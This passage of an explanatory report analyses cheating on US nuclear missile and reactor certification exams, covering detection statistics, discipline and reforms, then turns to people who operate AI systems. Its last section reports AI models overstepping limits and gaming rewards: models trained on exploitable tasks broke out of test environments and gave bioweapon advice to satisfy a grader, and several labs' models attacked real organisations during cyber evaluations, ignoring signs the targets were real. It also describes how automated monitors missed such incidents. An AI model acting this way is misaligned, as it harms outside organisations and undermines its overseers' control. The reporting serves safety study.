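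| Chance of flagging an innocent pair | Matches needed | Innocent pairs flagged | Chance of catching the copier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 58 | 180 | 78% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 60 | 18 | 53% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 62 | 2 | 26% |
| 1 in 360,000 | 65 | 0.05 | 4% |

If five people had copied, an analyst using the one-in-1,000 threshold would flag about 18 innocent pairs and fewer than three guilty ones, so most of the suspects would be innocent, as with polygraphs. A threshold strict enough to avoid false accusations would miss nearly everyone who copied.

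Omega is much more useful for testing a suspicion than for finding one. If the 190 candidates sit in rows, there are fewer than 190 pairs of neighbours, and the one-in-1,000 threshold will probably flag no innocent pair among them. The Braidwood plant sent the NRC a seating chart with its candidates' answer sheets, which would make it possible to compare only neighbours. At Malmstrom, officers texted each other the answers, so a seating chart would have been useless, but investigators could have compared the answers of officers who texted each other shortly before a test.

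Even a very high omega can have an innocent explanation. Two candidates who learned the same mistake from the same instructor will give the same wrong answer, and this could happen often in a reactor class, which may spend nearly two years together. A class of ten is also too small to show how common each wrong answer usually is.

### When nearly everyone gets 100 percent

Omega fails on a test like the missileers' because there are hardly any wrong answers to compare. Suppose two officers both get 30 out of 30, and one of them would normally get 95 percent. The expected number of matches is 28.5 and the standard deviation is about 1.2, so omega is only about 1.3 even though every answer matches. The one-in-1,000 threshold is about 3.1, which the officers couldn't reach however much they cheated, because they can't match on more than 30 questions.

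A pair of perfect scores would reach the threshold only if the suspect normally scored about 76 percent or less. Analysts also usually estimate ability from the same test, so a cheater who scores 100 percent looks like an expert, whose answers should match those of other experts.

Unusual improvement has the same problem. An analyst can compare a candidate's gain *G* with the average gain *A* of people who retake the exam:

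*z* = (*G* − *A*) / (√2 × *e*)

Here *e* is the typical error in a single score, and the √2 accounts for errors in both scores. Suppose the error is 4 points, and a candidate scores 74 the first time and 92 the second. If people didn't normally improve, the chance of gaining at least 18 points by luck would be about one in 1,400. But if they improve by 8 points on average, about one honest candidate in 26 would gain at least that much. The method can't detect cheating by a missileer who goes from 28 right answers to 30, because the improvement is too small.

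On a computer-based exam, analysts can also look at response times. Someone who has already seen a long calculation may answer it in a few seconds. Analysts usually compare logarithms, because people's times vary by percentages more than by fixed numbers of seconds:

*z* = (ln *t* − ln *T*) / *s*

*T* is the time expected for that question and that candidate, *t* is the actual time, and *s* is the usual variation in the logarithm of the time. With an expected time of 81 seconds, an actual time of 20 and a variation of 0.4, *z* is −3.5. A candidate would be this quick about once in 4,300 questions. If 190 people answer 75 questions each, about three answers should be this quick even if nobody cheats. A single quick answer may also be a guess, so a long run of quick and correct answers is much better evidence. The method doesn't work on paper exams like Braidwood's.

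### Why new questions reveal more

A candidate who has memorised stolen answers will do well on old questions but not on new ones. An analyst can measure the gap:

*z* = (*P*old − *P*new) / √[*P*(1 − *P*)(1/*n*old + 1/*n*new)]

*P*old and *P*new are the shares of old and new questions the candidate gets right, *P* is the share for the whole exam, and the two *n*s are the numbers of old and new questions. If new questions are usually harder, the analyst should first subtract the average gap for all candidates.

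Suppose a 75-question exam has 56 old questions and 19 new ones, and a candidate gets 54 of the old ones right but only 11 of the new ones. The total of 65, or 87 percent, is a comfortable pass. The formula gives a *z* of about 4.3, which overstates the evidence because there are so few new questions. If the new questions are as easy as the old ones, the exact probability of a gap this large is about one in 7,000. The more serious problem is that the candidate got only 58 percent of the new questions right.

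This method can also work when scores are close to 100 percent, at least for a group. Suppose 190 missileers who know 95 percent of the material take a test with 20 old questions and 10 new ones, and 67 of them have the answers to the old questions. The group will get about 5 percent of the new questions wrong but only 3.2 percent of the old ones. A commander who saw a similar gap every month would have good reason to investigate.

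The gap between scores on old and new questions wouldn't show who had cheated, since even an officer who had memorised every old answer would have a 60 percent chance of getting all ten new questions right. One month's result wouldn't prove much either, because ten new questions could easily be a little harder than average. The Air Force could check whether they were harder by giving the same old and new questions to officers who couldn't have seen any of them.

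Unlike the other methods, new questions make cheating less useful as well as easier to detect. If all 30 questions had been new, the stolen answers would have been useless. Adding even a few new questions to every test would have been an easy precaution at both Malmstrom and Charleston.

Examiners can combine several kinds of evidence of cheating. An innocent candidate might look suspicious on one measure by chance, but is much less likely to look suspicious on several unrelated ones. In 2024 the organisations that run the US medical licensing exam invalidated the results of more than 800 people with links to Nepal, citing improbably similar answers and unusual response times among their reasons.

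### The retest of January 2014

Soon after the Air Force discovered the cheating at Malmstrom, Admiral Cecil Haney, head of US Strategic Command, ordered the whole missile force to retake the proficiency exam. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *ICBM Force Retakes Nuclear Proficiency Exam* reports that 472 officers had done so by 17 January. Of these, 95.6 percent passed and 21 failed, which a Pentagon spokesman said was in line with historical averages.

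The 95.6 percent pass rate was reassuring about the officers' knowledge. If the exam was like the monthly tests, with 30 questions and a pass mark of 27, officers who each knew about 95.5 percent of the material would be expected to pass at that rate. But only about 25 percent of them, or about 119 of the 472, would be expected to get a perfect score. The Pentagon did not give the number of perfect scores.

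A normal pass rate couldn't show whether officers had previously been cheating to turn passes into perfect scores. Suppose a third of them had used shared answers on earlier tests:

| | Everyone honest | A third use shared answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 95.6% | 97.1% |
| Perfect score | 25% | 50% |

The cheating would double the number of perfect scores but raise the pass rate by only 1.5 points. In a group of 472, chance alone could easily change the pass rate by that much. The real effect was probably smaller, because even if all 67 Malmstrom officers who received test material had used it, the pass rate for the whole force would have risen by about half a point.

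The Air Force could have learned more by comparing each officer's new score with earlier ones. If the share of perfect scores at a base had fallen from 60 to 25 percent, investigators would have had good reason to look for cheating there. Officers could have blamed a lack of time to revise, but then more of them should have failed. The comparison would also have provided better evidence about the other two missile bases than asking people there to confess.

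The retest gives some support to the claim that the cheats could have passed honestly. The Air Force had already suspended the 34 officers it suspected at the time, so they didn't take it. But investigators eventually confirmed misconduct by 79 officers, so at least 45 weren't yet under suspicion. If all 45 took the retest, at least 24 must have passed, because only 21 people in the whole force failed. The true number was probably higher, unless nearly everyone who failed had cheated.

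### AI and exams at home

Many certifying bodies began letting candidates take exams at home during the COVID-19 pandemic. A proctor usually watches through a webcam, while software records the screen and blocks other programs. In 2020, before AI chatbots were common, Diana Steger and colleagues combined dozens of studies of ability tests and found that scores were about 0.2 standard deviations higher without supervision. That is enough to move an average candidate from the 50th percentile to the 58th. The difference was larger when candidates could easily look up the answers.

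AI makes this kind of cheating much easier, because the candidate no longer has to know what to search for. In 2025 the American start-up Cluely advertised an AI assistant that was supposed to stay invisible when its user shared a screen, as a way to "cheat on everything". A candidate can also point a phone at the screen from outside the webcam's view.

Two large examining bodies have decided to return most candidates to in-person exams. ACCA, a British accountancy body, announced in December 2025 that it would end remote exams from March 2026 except in special circumstances. Its chief executive said cheating methods were advancing faster than the safeguards. The Law School Admission Council, which runs the main entrance exam for American law schools, decided to require most candidates to take it at a test centre from August 2026 because of concerns about cheating.

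These decisions show that the examiners had lost confidence in remote proctoring. They don't show how many people had cheated, because examiners know only about the people they catch. Technical failures can also disrupt remote exams, as they did California's partly remote bar exam in February 2025. The state returned to in-person bar exams that July.

The methods that expose stolen answers are much less effective against AI. Memorising last year's exam doesn't help a candidate with a new question, but an AI model can often answer a new question as easily as an old one. Two candidates who use the same model may make the same mistakes, which omega could detect, but a good model makes few mistakes. Response times may be more useful, since a candidate who has to consult a model might take about as long over easy questions as over hard ones, although a candidate who knows this can wait before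 answering.

Supervised rooms therefore matter more than they used to, though they still depend on an honest proctor. They also cost less for nuclear plants and missile bases than for ACCA, because operators already come to work there and often need to use a simulator on site. An officer who wanted a chatbot's help with launch procedures might also have to give it classified material, which would be a serious offence in itself.

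Unsupervised tests in ordinary training courses are easier to cheat on. In February 2026 the *Australian Financial Review* reported that the accounting firm KPMG had fined a partner in Australia A$10,000 for using AI to answer a test in an internal course on AI. In 1979, before such tools existed, the supervisor at Three Mile Island needed a knowledgeable subordinate to do his take-home exam, and that subordinate could later tell investigators what had happened.

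## Investigating, disciplining and reforming after cheating

When a certifying body discovers cheating, it usually has to act before it knows who took part. It takes the suspects off duty, finds people to cover their shifts, and retests everyone else. It then works out who did what, sets penalties, decides whether supervisors were at fault, and changes the conditions that led people to cheat. The Air Force and the Navy both went through these steps in 2014 but made very different choices.

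### Covering the shifts

Suspicion eventually fell on 100 Malmstrom missileers, about half of the base's crew force. Malmstrom has 15 launch centres with two officers in each, so if a shift lasts 24 hours, the base has to fill about 900 individual shifts a month. Each officer would work four or five shifts a month if 200 were available, but nine if only 100 were. Removing suspects therefore creates a safety risk of its own, because the remaining officers get tired.

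The Air Force borrowed crews from its other two missile bases and sent Malmstrom most of the new graduates from missile training. Lieutenant General Wilson told reporters at the March briefing that the base would return to full strength within three months. This was a sensible solution, although nobody had searched phones for evidence of cheating at the bases that lent the crews.

The retest came almost immediately. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the whole missile force had about a day to take it, leaving little time to share the new answers. At that stage, a commander mainly needs to know whether the people still on duty can do the job.

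The Navy had an easier staffing problem, because its suspects worked on a training reactor and not on weapons that must always be ready.

### Establishing who did what

The Air Force identified half of the first 34 implicated officers through their own admissions. Investigators had evidence that one officer had sent answers to 16 others. When the Air Force then approached the rest of Malmstrom's crews, 17 more admitted that they at least knew about the shared material, MilitarySpot reported.

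Those admissions give a rough idea of how well direct questions work. The Air Force eventually confirmed misconduct by 79 officers. If they included all of the first 34, then 62 were outside the original group of 17, and 17 of those 62, or 27 percent, admitted misconduct when asked. They knew that investigators already had some of their colleagues' phones. People with less reason to expect exposure would probably have been less likely to confess.

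The Air Force could check most accusations against text messages, and its investigators dismissed 9 of the 88 cases they reviewed, or about 10 percent. At Charleston, Admiral Richardson cleared 32 of 78 suspects, or 41 percent. He may have been more lenient, but the evidence may also have been weaker, since stolen files and spoken tips leave fewer traces than texts.

The evidence against one sailor accused of cheating was thin, according to Calcagni Law's *Administrative Separation Action for Navy Petty Officer*. His defence lawyer published this account as advertising, and it gives only one side. The Navy had statements from two former colleagues, who first denied any involvement, then admitted cheating and named him, and finally refused to say more. He had 48 hours' notice of his disciplinary hearing and about 30 minutes to read a redacted file. An admiral found him guilty and reduced his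 rank and pay. When the Navy tried to discharge him, a board of three held a full hearing, at which the Navy called no witnesses, and voted unanimously to keep him.

If the lawyer's account is accurate, the Navy punished him before giving him a fair chance to answer the accusation, though the board's decision doesn't prove he was innocent. Speed matters much more when a certifying body suspends someone from duty than when it ends their career, because a suspension is temporary and protects the public.

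### From a letter to a court-martial

The mildest military penalties are letters of counselling, admonishment and reprimand, which go in a person's file. Nonjudicial punishment is more severe, and allows a commander to decide guilt without a trial and take away pay or rank. A court-martial, which is a criminal trial, is more severe still.

| | Air Force, Malmstrom | Navy, Charleston |
|---|---|---|
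| People implicated | 100 | 78 |
| Cleared | 9 | 32 |
| Cases with criminal investigators | 9 | 10 |
| Known penalties | 16 nonjudicial punishments and mostly letters for the others | 34 discharges and 2 suspended punishments |
| Supervisors | 9 removed and 1 resigned | 1 verbal warning |

Lowther gave the most complete public count of the Air Force penalties in February 2015. The 16 officers lost pay and received a reprimand. Another officer got only a written record of a verbal warning, one left the Air Force before it could act, and four cases were still open. Lowther mentions no courts-martial, although Wilson had said they were possible. Eight of the nine cases that criminal investigators kept in March 2014 concerned mishandling classified information. Three of the nine also involved suspected drug use.

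General Mark Welsh, the Air Force's top officer, said at the time that those who cheated "don't have a future with us", according to Government Executive's *A Pass-Fail Exam Is All That Stands Between Air Force Officers*. Most of the officers weren't dismissed, but letters can end an officer's chances of promotion, so he may have been right in the long run.

The punishments were also fairly mild by the base's own standards. Malmstrom Air Force Base's *Military Justice Summary* (2021) explains that nonjudicial punishment is normally for minor offences that need more than an administrative response. It reports that a captain in one of the missile squadrons received it in late 2020 for being drunk on duty and lost $3,500 in pay. Most of the officers who cheated on nuclear tests received lighter punishments than the captain.

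The Navy was much harsher. It removed 34 sailors from the nuclear programme and began discharging them, as CBS News' *Navy kicks out 34 for cheating on nuclear training tests* reported in August 2014. The final number may be slightly lower, since the sailor the board kept was probably one of them. The ten alleged ringleaders were still under criminal investigation that month, and the Navy doesn't appear to have announced the outcome.

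Treating the two groups differently was arguably reasonable. The Charleston sailors had used stolen answers to qualify, so the Navy had no good evidence that they had ever been competent. The missileers were already qualified, and most could probably have passed honestly. The Air Force also had a practical reason for leniency, because expelling 79 officers would have removed 40 percent of Malmstrom's crews. The Navy could replace 34 instructors more easily. If a whole workforce cheats, the certifying body can't credibly threaten to dismiss everyone, which is another reason to catch cheating while few people are involved.

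### How the NRC penalises people and companies

The NRC doesn't employ the operators it licenses, so it can't cut their pay or demote them. Its usual penalty for an individual is a notice of violation, a formal finding that the person broke a rule. It can also suspend or revoke a licence, ban someone from nuclear work, or refer a case to prosecutors, as happened with the Three Mile Island supervisor who was convicted.

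The NRC's *2025 Individual Actions* (2025) lists ten notices issued to named people between January and August of that year. Nine were at Severity Level III and one at Level IV, on a scale where Level I is the most serious. One went to a former operator at Arkansas Nuclear One who had visited non-work websites hundreds of times while on watch. Another went to an operator at the Oconee plant in South Carolina who had done licensed work under the influence of alcohol.

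A notice doesn't carry a fine, but the NRC publishes it with the person's name. Any future employer in the industry can find it, so even a moderate finding has a lasting effect on the person's career. The NRC's penalties for individuals are narrower than those of the armed forces because the employer usually adds its own penalties.

Companies can face fines or a confirmatory order, a legally binding agreement to make specific changes. Constellation Energy agreed to such an order over a 2023 accident at its Quad Cities plant in Illinois, according to WVIK's *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission releases investigation findings alleging operator misconduct*. Workers had set coolant valves incorrectly, and water drained from the reactor and sprayed two people. Employees then recorded the event inaccurately and deliberately failed to report it. One operator admitted falsifying reports and said he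 had feared retaliation from management. Two workers lost their jobs. The company promised more training and safety measures, including a survey of staff at all its nuclear plants.

The order is useful because it deals with the operator's fear of retaliation. If the NRC had only penalised the operator, managers at the plant would have had no reason to change, and the next person to make a mistake might also have hidden it.

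### Should commanders pay for cheating they didn't know about?

The Air Force removed nine leaders, almost the entire chain of command over Malmstrom's crews. They were the commander and deputy commander of the operations group, four squadron commanders, two directors of operations, and the officer in charge of standardisation and evaluation. They moved to staff jobs and received letters of admonishment or reprimand. ABC News' *9 Air Force Commanders Fired for Cheating Scandal* (2014) reported that this would in effect end their advancement. Colonel Robert Stanley, who commanded the wing, resigned.

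None of them had taken part in the cheating. Wilson said they hadn't known about it "in any way, shape or form" but should have. A reporter asked whether he was punishing them for micromanaging their crews or for failing to notice what the crews were doing. Wilson answered that a commander can know what goes on in a squadron without directing everyone's actions. His distinction is fair, because a commander who studies every test score may still not know how people get them.

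The main argument for removing the nine commanders is that command includes a duty to find out what is happening in the unit. If ignorance were a complete defence, commanders would have a reason to avoid learning about misconduct. Removal also doesn't have to be a punishment, since a leader who misses cheating by 40 percent of a crew force may be wrong for the job even if they did nothing dishonest.

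The main argument against punishing these officers is that they probably inherited the problem. Welsh said that the misconduct involved about 40 percent of each of the three missile squadrons. If the cheating had depended on who commanded a squadron, the rates should have differed more. The similar rates suggest a cause at the level of the base or the whole missile force. Air Force investigators found fault with leaders far above the wing, but the Air Force punished nobody above that level, according to the Observer-Reporter's *Air Force nuclear test cheating related to flawed leadership*.

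Punishing commanders whenever cheating comes to light also discourages them from looking for it. Suppose a service removes the commander every time cheating is exposed. A commander suspects cheating, and each year there is a 15 percent chance that someone else will expose it. Over a two-year posting, a commander who ignores the suspicion has about a 28 percent chance of losing the job, while one who investigates and finds the cheating is certain to lose it.

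A better rule would judge supervisors by what they could have seen and give them credit for finding problems themselves. The NRC gave the Grand Gulf plant similar credit when it dropped a proposed fine because the plant had found and corrected the misconduct. Under this rule, the removal of Malmstrom's evaluation officer is the easiest to justify, because that officer's job was to make sure the tests were valid.

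The Navy's leniency is harder to justify. Richardson gave one officer a verbal warning for poor oversight of the exam programme. According to Bradley, the Navy didn't punish the executive officer who approved the exams. His short time in the job clears him of blame for the theft, but it doesn't excuse approving an exam that had hardly changed in a decade.

Removing commanders hasn't permanently solved the missile force's problems. A reporter at the March briefing pointed out that the Air Force had announced similar firings and reforms six years earlier. *Air Force Commander of Nuclear Missile Maintenance at Malmstrom Fired After Investigation* (2024) reports that the Air Force dismissed the officer in charge of missile maintenance at Malmstrom in late 2024, and that this was one of several removals at nuclear missile and bomber bases that year. These later cases were unrelated to exam cheating,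 but they suggest that new leaders change little if working conditions stay the same.

### Should silence carry a heavy penalty?

The Air Force treated it as misconduct to know about the cheating and not report it. A heavy penalty for silence should make people more willing to report, but it can make anyone who has already kept quiet for a while less willing.

Let *S* be the penalty for staying silent, *q* the chance that someone else exposes the cheating, and *R* the personal cost of reporting, such as lost friends. Someone who has just found out and cares only about their own interests will report if

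*R* < *qS*

A larger penalty makes this more likely. But someone who has known for a year has already broken the rule, so they face *R* + *S* if they report now and can expect only *qS* if they stay silent. Silence is always the smaller loss because *q* can't be more than 1, and raising the penalty widens the gap.

Suppose *R* is 2, *S* is 10 and *q* is 0.3. A newcomer loses 2 by reporting and expects to lose 3 by staying silent, so the newcomer reports. Someone who has already waited loses 12 by reporting and expects to lose 3 by staying silent, so that person stays silent. If the penalty *S* doubles to 20, those last two figures become 22 and 6.

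The obvious remedy is leniency for people who come forward late. If reporting reduces the penalty to a fraction *c* of *S*, a latecomer will report when *R* < (*q* − *c*)*S*. With a full amnesty, *c* is zero and the latecomer in the example faces the same choice as the newcomer. A small reduction would achieve nothing, because *c* has to be lower than *q*, the chance of exposure.

People also act from conscience and loyalty, but the events of 2014 fit this reasoning fairly well. The Charleston sailor who reported the cheating had only recently been offered the answers. The news from Malmstrom had made him think that exposure was more likely, so it raised *q* rather than *S*.

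An amnesty can reward people who should have spoken sooner, including someone who used stolen answers for years and reported the scheme just before it collapsed. A certifying body could limit this by giving full protection only to people who knew about the cheating but didn't take part, and a reduced penalty to the first participant who comes forward. Anyone who used the answers should still have to retake the exam, because their original score isn't evidence that they can do the job.

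The Air Force has traded leniency for evidence in a drug case. In 2016 an airman at F.E. Warren who had distributed LSD confessed and became an informant. CBS News reported that his work produced evidence against ten other airmen. He served five months in confinement but avoided a punitive discharge. He confessed only after investigators had summoned him, though, and it is harder to get someone to speak before an investigation begins.

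### What the Air Force changed

Wilson announced that missileers' monthly tests would be pass/fail. The pass mark would stay at 90 percent, but nobody would keep the exact scores. He also planned to copy three things from aircrews: a published question file, a short list of emergency steps to memorise, and a full evaluation about every 17 months.

The question file covers up to 500 things that a crew member must know, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. An officer can realistically learn all of it, which wasn't possible when the questions had no clear limit.

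The full evaluation would work like an aircrew's, except that the evaluator would watch a real shift instead of a flight. A reporter objected that an evaluator can't watch anyone launch a missile. Wilson replied that crews make many other decisions on a normal shift, and that the simulator would cover emergencies.

Under the old system, a missileer took 51 written tests in 17 months. If the Air Force had copied the aircrews' schedule exactly, the number would have fallen to about 25, most of them on material that crews already had. The few tests that mattered most would also have been easier to secure.

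The Air Force also set out to separate training from evaluation again. Within a year, according to Lowther, it had gone further than pass/fail and replaced the monthly tests with an extra monthly simulator session, where crews could practise their weak points without risking disqualification. New missileers would spend three years on crews and the next three as instructors or evaluators, so that more experienced people would teach and evaluate crews. The evaluation schedule gave new officers time to learn the weapon before facing the same standard as an experienced commander, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFGSC Rolls Out Missileer Cure*.

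Other changes dealt with the working conditions behind the cheating. Lowther reports that the Air Force moved $160 million to the missile force, bought 95 trucks to replace worn-out ones, and restored two mid-level officers to each missile squadron. The Air Force's Global Strike Command received funding for 1,102 more posts, over 700 of them in the missile force.

The Navy made fewer public changes. It tightened access to its exams, and its investigators recommended changing the questions and making the exams less predictable.

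### Does pass/fail lower the standard?

Critics of pass/fail grading can argue that people who handle nuclear weapons should aim for more than 90 percent. If test records show only a pass or a fail, officers may learn just enough to pass.

But officers who study only enough to pass still have to learn a lot. An officer has to know about 97 percent of the material to fail only about one 30-question test in 100. As long as failing has consequences, a sensible officer will study well past the passing mark. Pass/fail grading also removes most of the strongest officers' reason to cheat, because they almost never fail but often miss a perfect score.

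Pass/fail grading does much less for weaker officers, who would still fail sometimes and might still want the answers. The Charleston sailors cheated on an exam that they only had to pass. Pass/fail grading therefore mainly relieves the pressure to be perfect, and replacing the monthly tests with practice was probably the more important reform.

The Air Force also gave up one of the few ways to spot shared answers when it stopped keeping scores. It could have let an analyst keep the full results while commanders and promotion boards saw only passes and fails.

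### Did the reforms work?

Neither the Air Force nor its outside reviewers have published any measurement of whether cheating fell. Most of the available evidence is about whether the armed forces adopted the recommendations.

Lowther visited all three missile bases a year after the scandal, interviewed more than 50 people, and saw a stark improvement. He found that the Air Force had carried out, or was carrying out, 98 percent of the recommendations from its own survey of the bases. However, he had served on the investigation team. Some experienced missileers also told him they feared that later commanders would move the money elsewhere.

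The Secretary of Defense also ordered two wider reviews in 2014, one internal and one external. The Department of Defense (2014) says the teams visited every operational nuclear base in the country and interviewed more than a thousand people. The reviews found long-standing problems with leadership, investment and morale, many of which senior leaders hadn't known about.

Interviews can also miss a great deal. Larry Welch, the retired general who co-led the external review, had assessed the force before. PBS reported that the Air Force was described as "thoroughly professional" in 2013, while missileers at Malmstrom were texting each other test answers. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Investigator praised Air Force’s nuclear unit* noted that either the Air Force had read Welch's assessment too favourably or his inquiry had missed the signs.

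GAO reported that the department had divided the recommendations into 247 actions and had closed 165 of them by May 2021. But it found that a main measure of success, a survey of morale and working conditions, was unreliable because of data errors, missing answers and low response rates. It concluded that the department couldn't tell whether the changes had solved the underlying problems. This finding concerned the guards, not the missile crews, though the department used the same survey to track many of its other recommendations.

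In October 2022 the department told its components to check their measures every year, and GAO accepted this as sufficient. Most actions still open by then concerned equipment and other long-term programmes. None of this tracking shows how many people cheat on tests.

In the F.E. Warren drug case, the Air Force disciplined fourteen airmen, and courts-martial convicted six of them of using or distributing LSD, the Los Angeles Times (2018) reported. Most of them worked in security units, so the case provides almost no evidence about the new missileer tests, although it is sometimes cited as a sign that the reforms failed. It is more relevant to whether people report their colleagues. The ring operated for months, less than two years after the Air Force had told everyone to speak up, and investigators discovered it because one airman made a mistake on social media.

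The Air Force stopped giving the monthly tests, which almost certainly ended cheating on them. It is harder to know whether missileers cheat on the remaining tests. The absence of a new scandal would be weak evidence that they don't, since the cheating at both Malmstrom and Charleston went undetected for years.

An anonymous survey could provide better evidence while protecting each person who answers. Every officer secretly flips a coin. Those who get heads answer "yes", and those who get tails say truthfully whether they have cheated in the past year. A "yes" therefore doesn't reveal whether a particular officer cheated, but if a share *y* of all officers answer "yes", the share who cheated is about 2*y* − 1. If 55 percent of 500 officers said "yes", the estimate would be 10 percent, with a margin of error of about 9 points. That would be precise enough to show whether the force still had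 a problem on the scale of Malmstrom's. The Air Force could repeat the survey every year without searching officers' phones.

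## Who operates advanced AI systems and what is required of them now

No regulator licenses the staff of AI companies in the way that the NRC licenses reactor operators, and nobody has agreed on which jobs such a licence would cover. At least four groups of people could count as operators:

| Group | What an error could do | What a betrayal could do |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who configure training and test runs | Teach a model harmful habits, or connect a test to real computers | Hide flaws in a model, or weaken a test so that a dangerous model passes |
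| Staff who monitor running agents and can stop them | Miss an attack, or stop it too late | Ignore or switch off the alarms |
| People with access to model weights or unrestricted models | Leave a copy or a password exposed | Steal the model, or use it for an attack |
| Professionals and soldiers who supervise AI in use | Approve a wrong diagnosis or a strike on the wrong target | Do harm deliberately and blame the machine |

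An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little human direction. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model.

### How each group can cause harm

Configuring a training run includes choosing the tasks a model practises and how the software rewards its answers. In 2019 Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT, reported that a change to their code had accidentally reversed the reward. Training then pushed the model towards the answers people had rated worst, which were sexually explicit. The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed only after it had finished.

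That model was too weak to do much damage, but companies still make mistakes of this kind. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes several at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Because of configuration errors, some runs had trained on the models' written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide what it is doing. Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month in April 2026 and found problems in more than 10 percent of the tasks. In some cases an automated monitor had correctly flagged a task, but a human reviewer had dismissed the warning as a false alarm.

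Anthropic then tested how bad the results could be by training a model on 80 real tasks that it could score well on by cheating. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment, attacked other companies' systems and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on making biological weapons. Anthropic picked the 80 tasks because they were flawed, so the experiment doesn't show what an ordinary number of mistakes would do. It is better evidence of what a saboteur could achieve by leaving flaws in place.

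One person can also change a model after its release. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI said that someone had changed the chatbot's standing instructions without authorisation, bypassing the usual review. It promised to stop employees from making such changes alone, which amounts to a two-person rule.

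Human monitors have far more to watch than any reactor crew. When Anthropic searched for undetected break-ins by its models, it scanned about 481 million transcripts, and the first automated stage flagged 9.2 million. At five minutes per transcript, reviewing the flagged ones would take one person about 425 years of full-time work. Anthropic used Claude to review them instead. Human monitors therefore mostly judge the few cases that software passes to them, and they may never see an attack that the software misses.

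Stolen model weights can't be recalled, and a thief can remove a model's safeguards by training it further. The best-documented theft at an AI company involved files about AI chips and data centres rather than weights. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied more than a thousand of the company's files to a personal account over about a year. According to the indictment, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google office to make it look as if he was at work while he was in China. As in the missile and submarine cases, a colleague's help made the misconduct harder to detect.

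People who supervise an AI system can become inattentive if it usually works. In 2018 an automated Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking at her phone. Federal investigators blamed the driver's distraction but also faulted Uber for supervising its drivers poorly. A few months earlier, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one.

Soldiers may have too little time to check a machine's output. In 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British aircraft, killing both crew members, after the battery's software misidentified the aircraft as a missile. The operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and the British inquiry found that the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system. The Patriot's software was simple compared with modern AI, but a crew supervising a more advanced system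 could be under the same pressure.

### The misconfigured tests of 2026

The strongest recent evidence about human error comes from tests by Irregular, a security company that AI laboratories hire to measure how well their models can hack. The laboratories switch off some safeguards for these tests, and the models search a simulated network for a hidden piece of information. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during such tests.

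Anthropic told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they did. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular. Irregular's engineers had also given a fictional company the name of a real website. They normally check for this but missed it because the site was little known, according to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*. One Claude model attacked the real company in four runs. In a different test, another model published a malicious software package, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it.

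The people who set up the tests could have prevented this without any advanced knowledge of AI. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody properly checked the connections before the tests or monitored the logs closely enough during them. The instructions also didn't say which systems the models were allowed to attack. Time pressure may have contributed, since Irregular typically had 48 to 72 hours to complete each evaluation, which involved at least thousands of simulations.

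A trial run would probably not have exposed the problem, because the models rarely used the open connection to attack anyone. Irregular puts the rate at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. At one in 10,000, a tester who carefully watched 100 trial runs would have about a 1 percent chance of seeing an attack, and would need about 6,900 runs for an even chance. Checking the connection directly would have revealed the problem immediately. Testers shouldn't take normal behaviour by the model as evidence that they have set up the test correctly.

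Nobody at Anthropic noticed the incidents until the company went looking for them. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test. Anthropic began its review two days later and examined 141,006 runs, but the search missed some transcripts. In August it found a fourth incident, which dated from January and had gone undetected for about seven months. Before the fourth incident was public, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained in a letter to Anthropic that nothing suggested the company's systems would ever have caught the break-ins on their own. The complaint seems fair, since another company's disclosure prompted the search.

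### How much was human error?

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, but it later revised this view. The models had ignored or misread strong evidence that they were on the real internet, and had recklessly pursued their task. When researchers replayed parts of one model's run with clearer signs that its environment was real, it still took offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

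The July report had also noted that the newest of the three models stopped once it identified its target as real. But that model continued the attack in most of the replays, so it may have stopped the first time only by chance.

Human error and the models' behaviour both contributed to the incidents. Anthropic believes that none of them would have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet as intended, which makes the set-up the easiest thing to fix. But an operator takes a large risk by relying on the model to recognise a mistake and stop, or by relying entirely on automated monitors. Anthropic found that one kind of monitor would have missed the worst incident because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated.

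Other laboratories had similar incidents in Irregular's tests. Semafor reports that models from OpenAI and Meta also compromised outside organisations, and that Irregular has since cut off internet access entirely for the models it tests. Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies in May. According to The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test*, Google told AFP that Gemini had stopped on its own each time and that the company didn't consider the incidents misalignment. Anthropic's replays are a reason to be cautious about Google's account, because stopping in three cases doesn't show what Gemini would usually do.

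*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports Irregular's position that the four companies had disclosed a single issue, which Irregular traces to one test scenario. Anthropic says its first three incidents each involved a different scenario, so a single scenario can't explain all of them. The open connection can explain all three, so changing one company name wouldn't have made the other tests safe.

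Operators can also cause trouble with a connection they opened on purpose. In late July the UK government's AI Security Institute gave models internet access so that they could download tools. It told them which simulated networks to attack but not how they could use the internet, according to OpenAI (2026). The institute later identified 19 events in which models had gone beyond the test, two of which involved an OpenAI model. Unlike Anthropic and Irregular, the institute noticed quickly, when its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days after the test began. Staff contained the activity within about an hour.

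### What the law requires

The main rules on the competence of people who work with AI don't require a special exam:

| Rule | Who it concerns | Exam | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 4 | Staff of companies that supply or use AI | No | Employers must support it |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | People who will oversee high-risk systems | No | None, because it covers the system's design |
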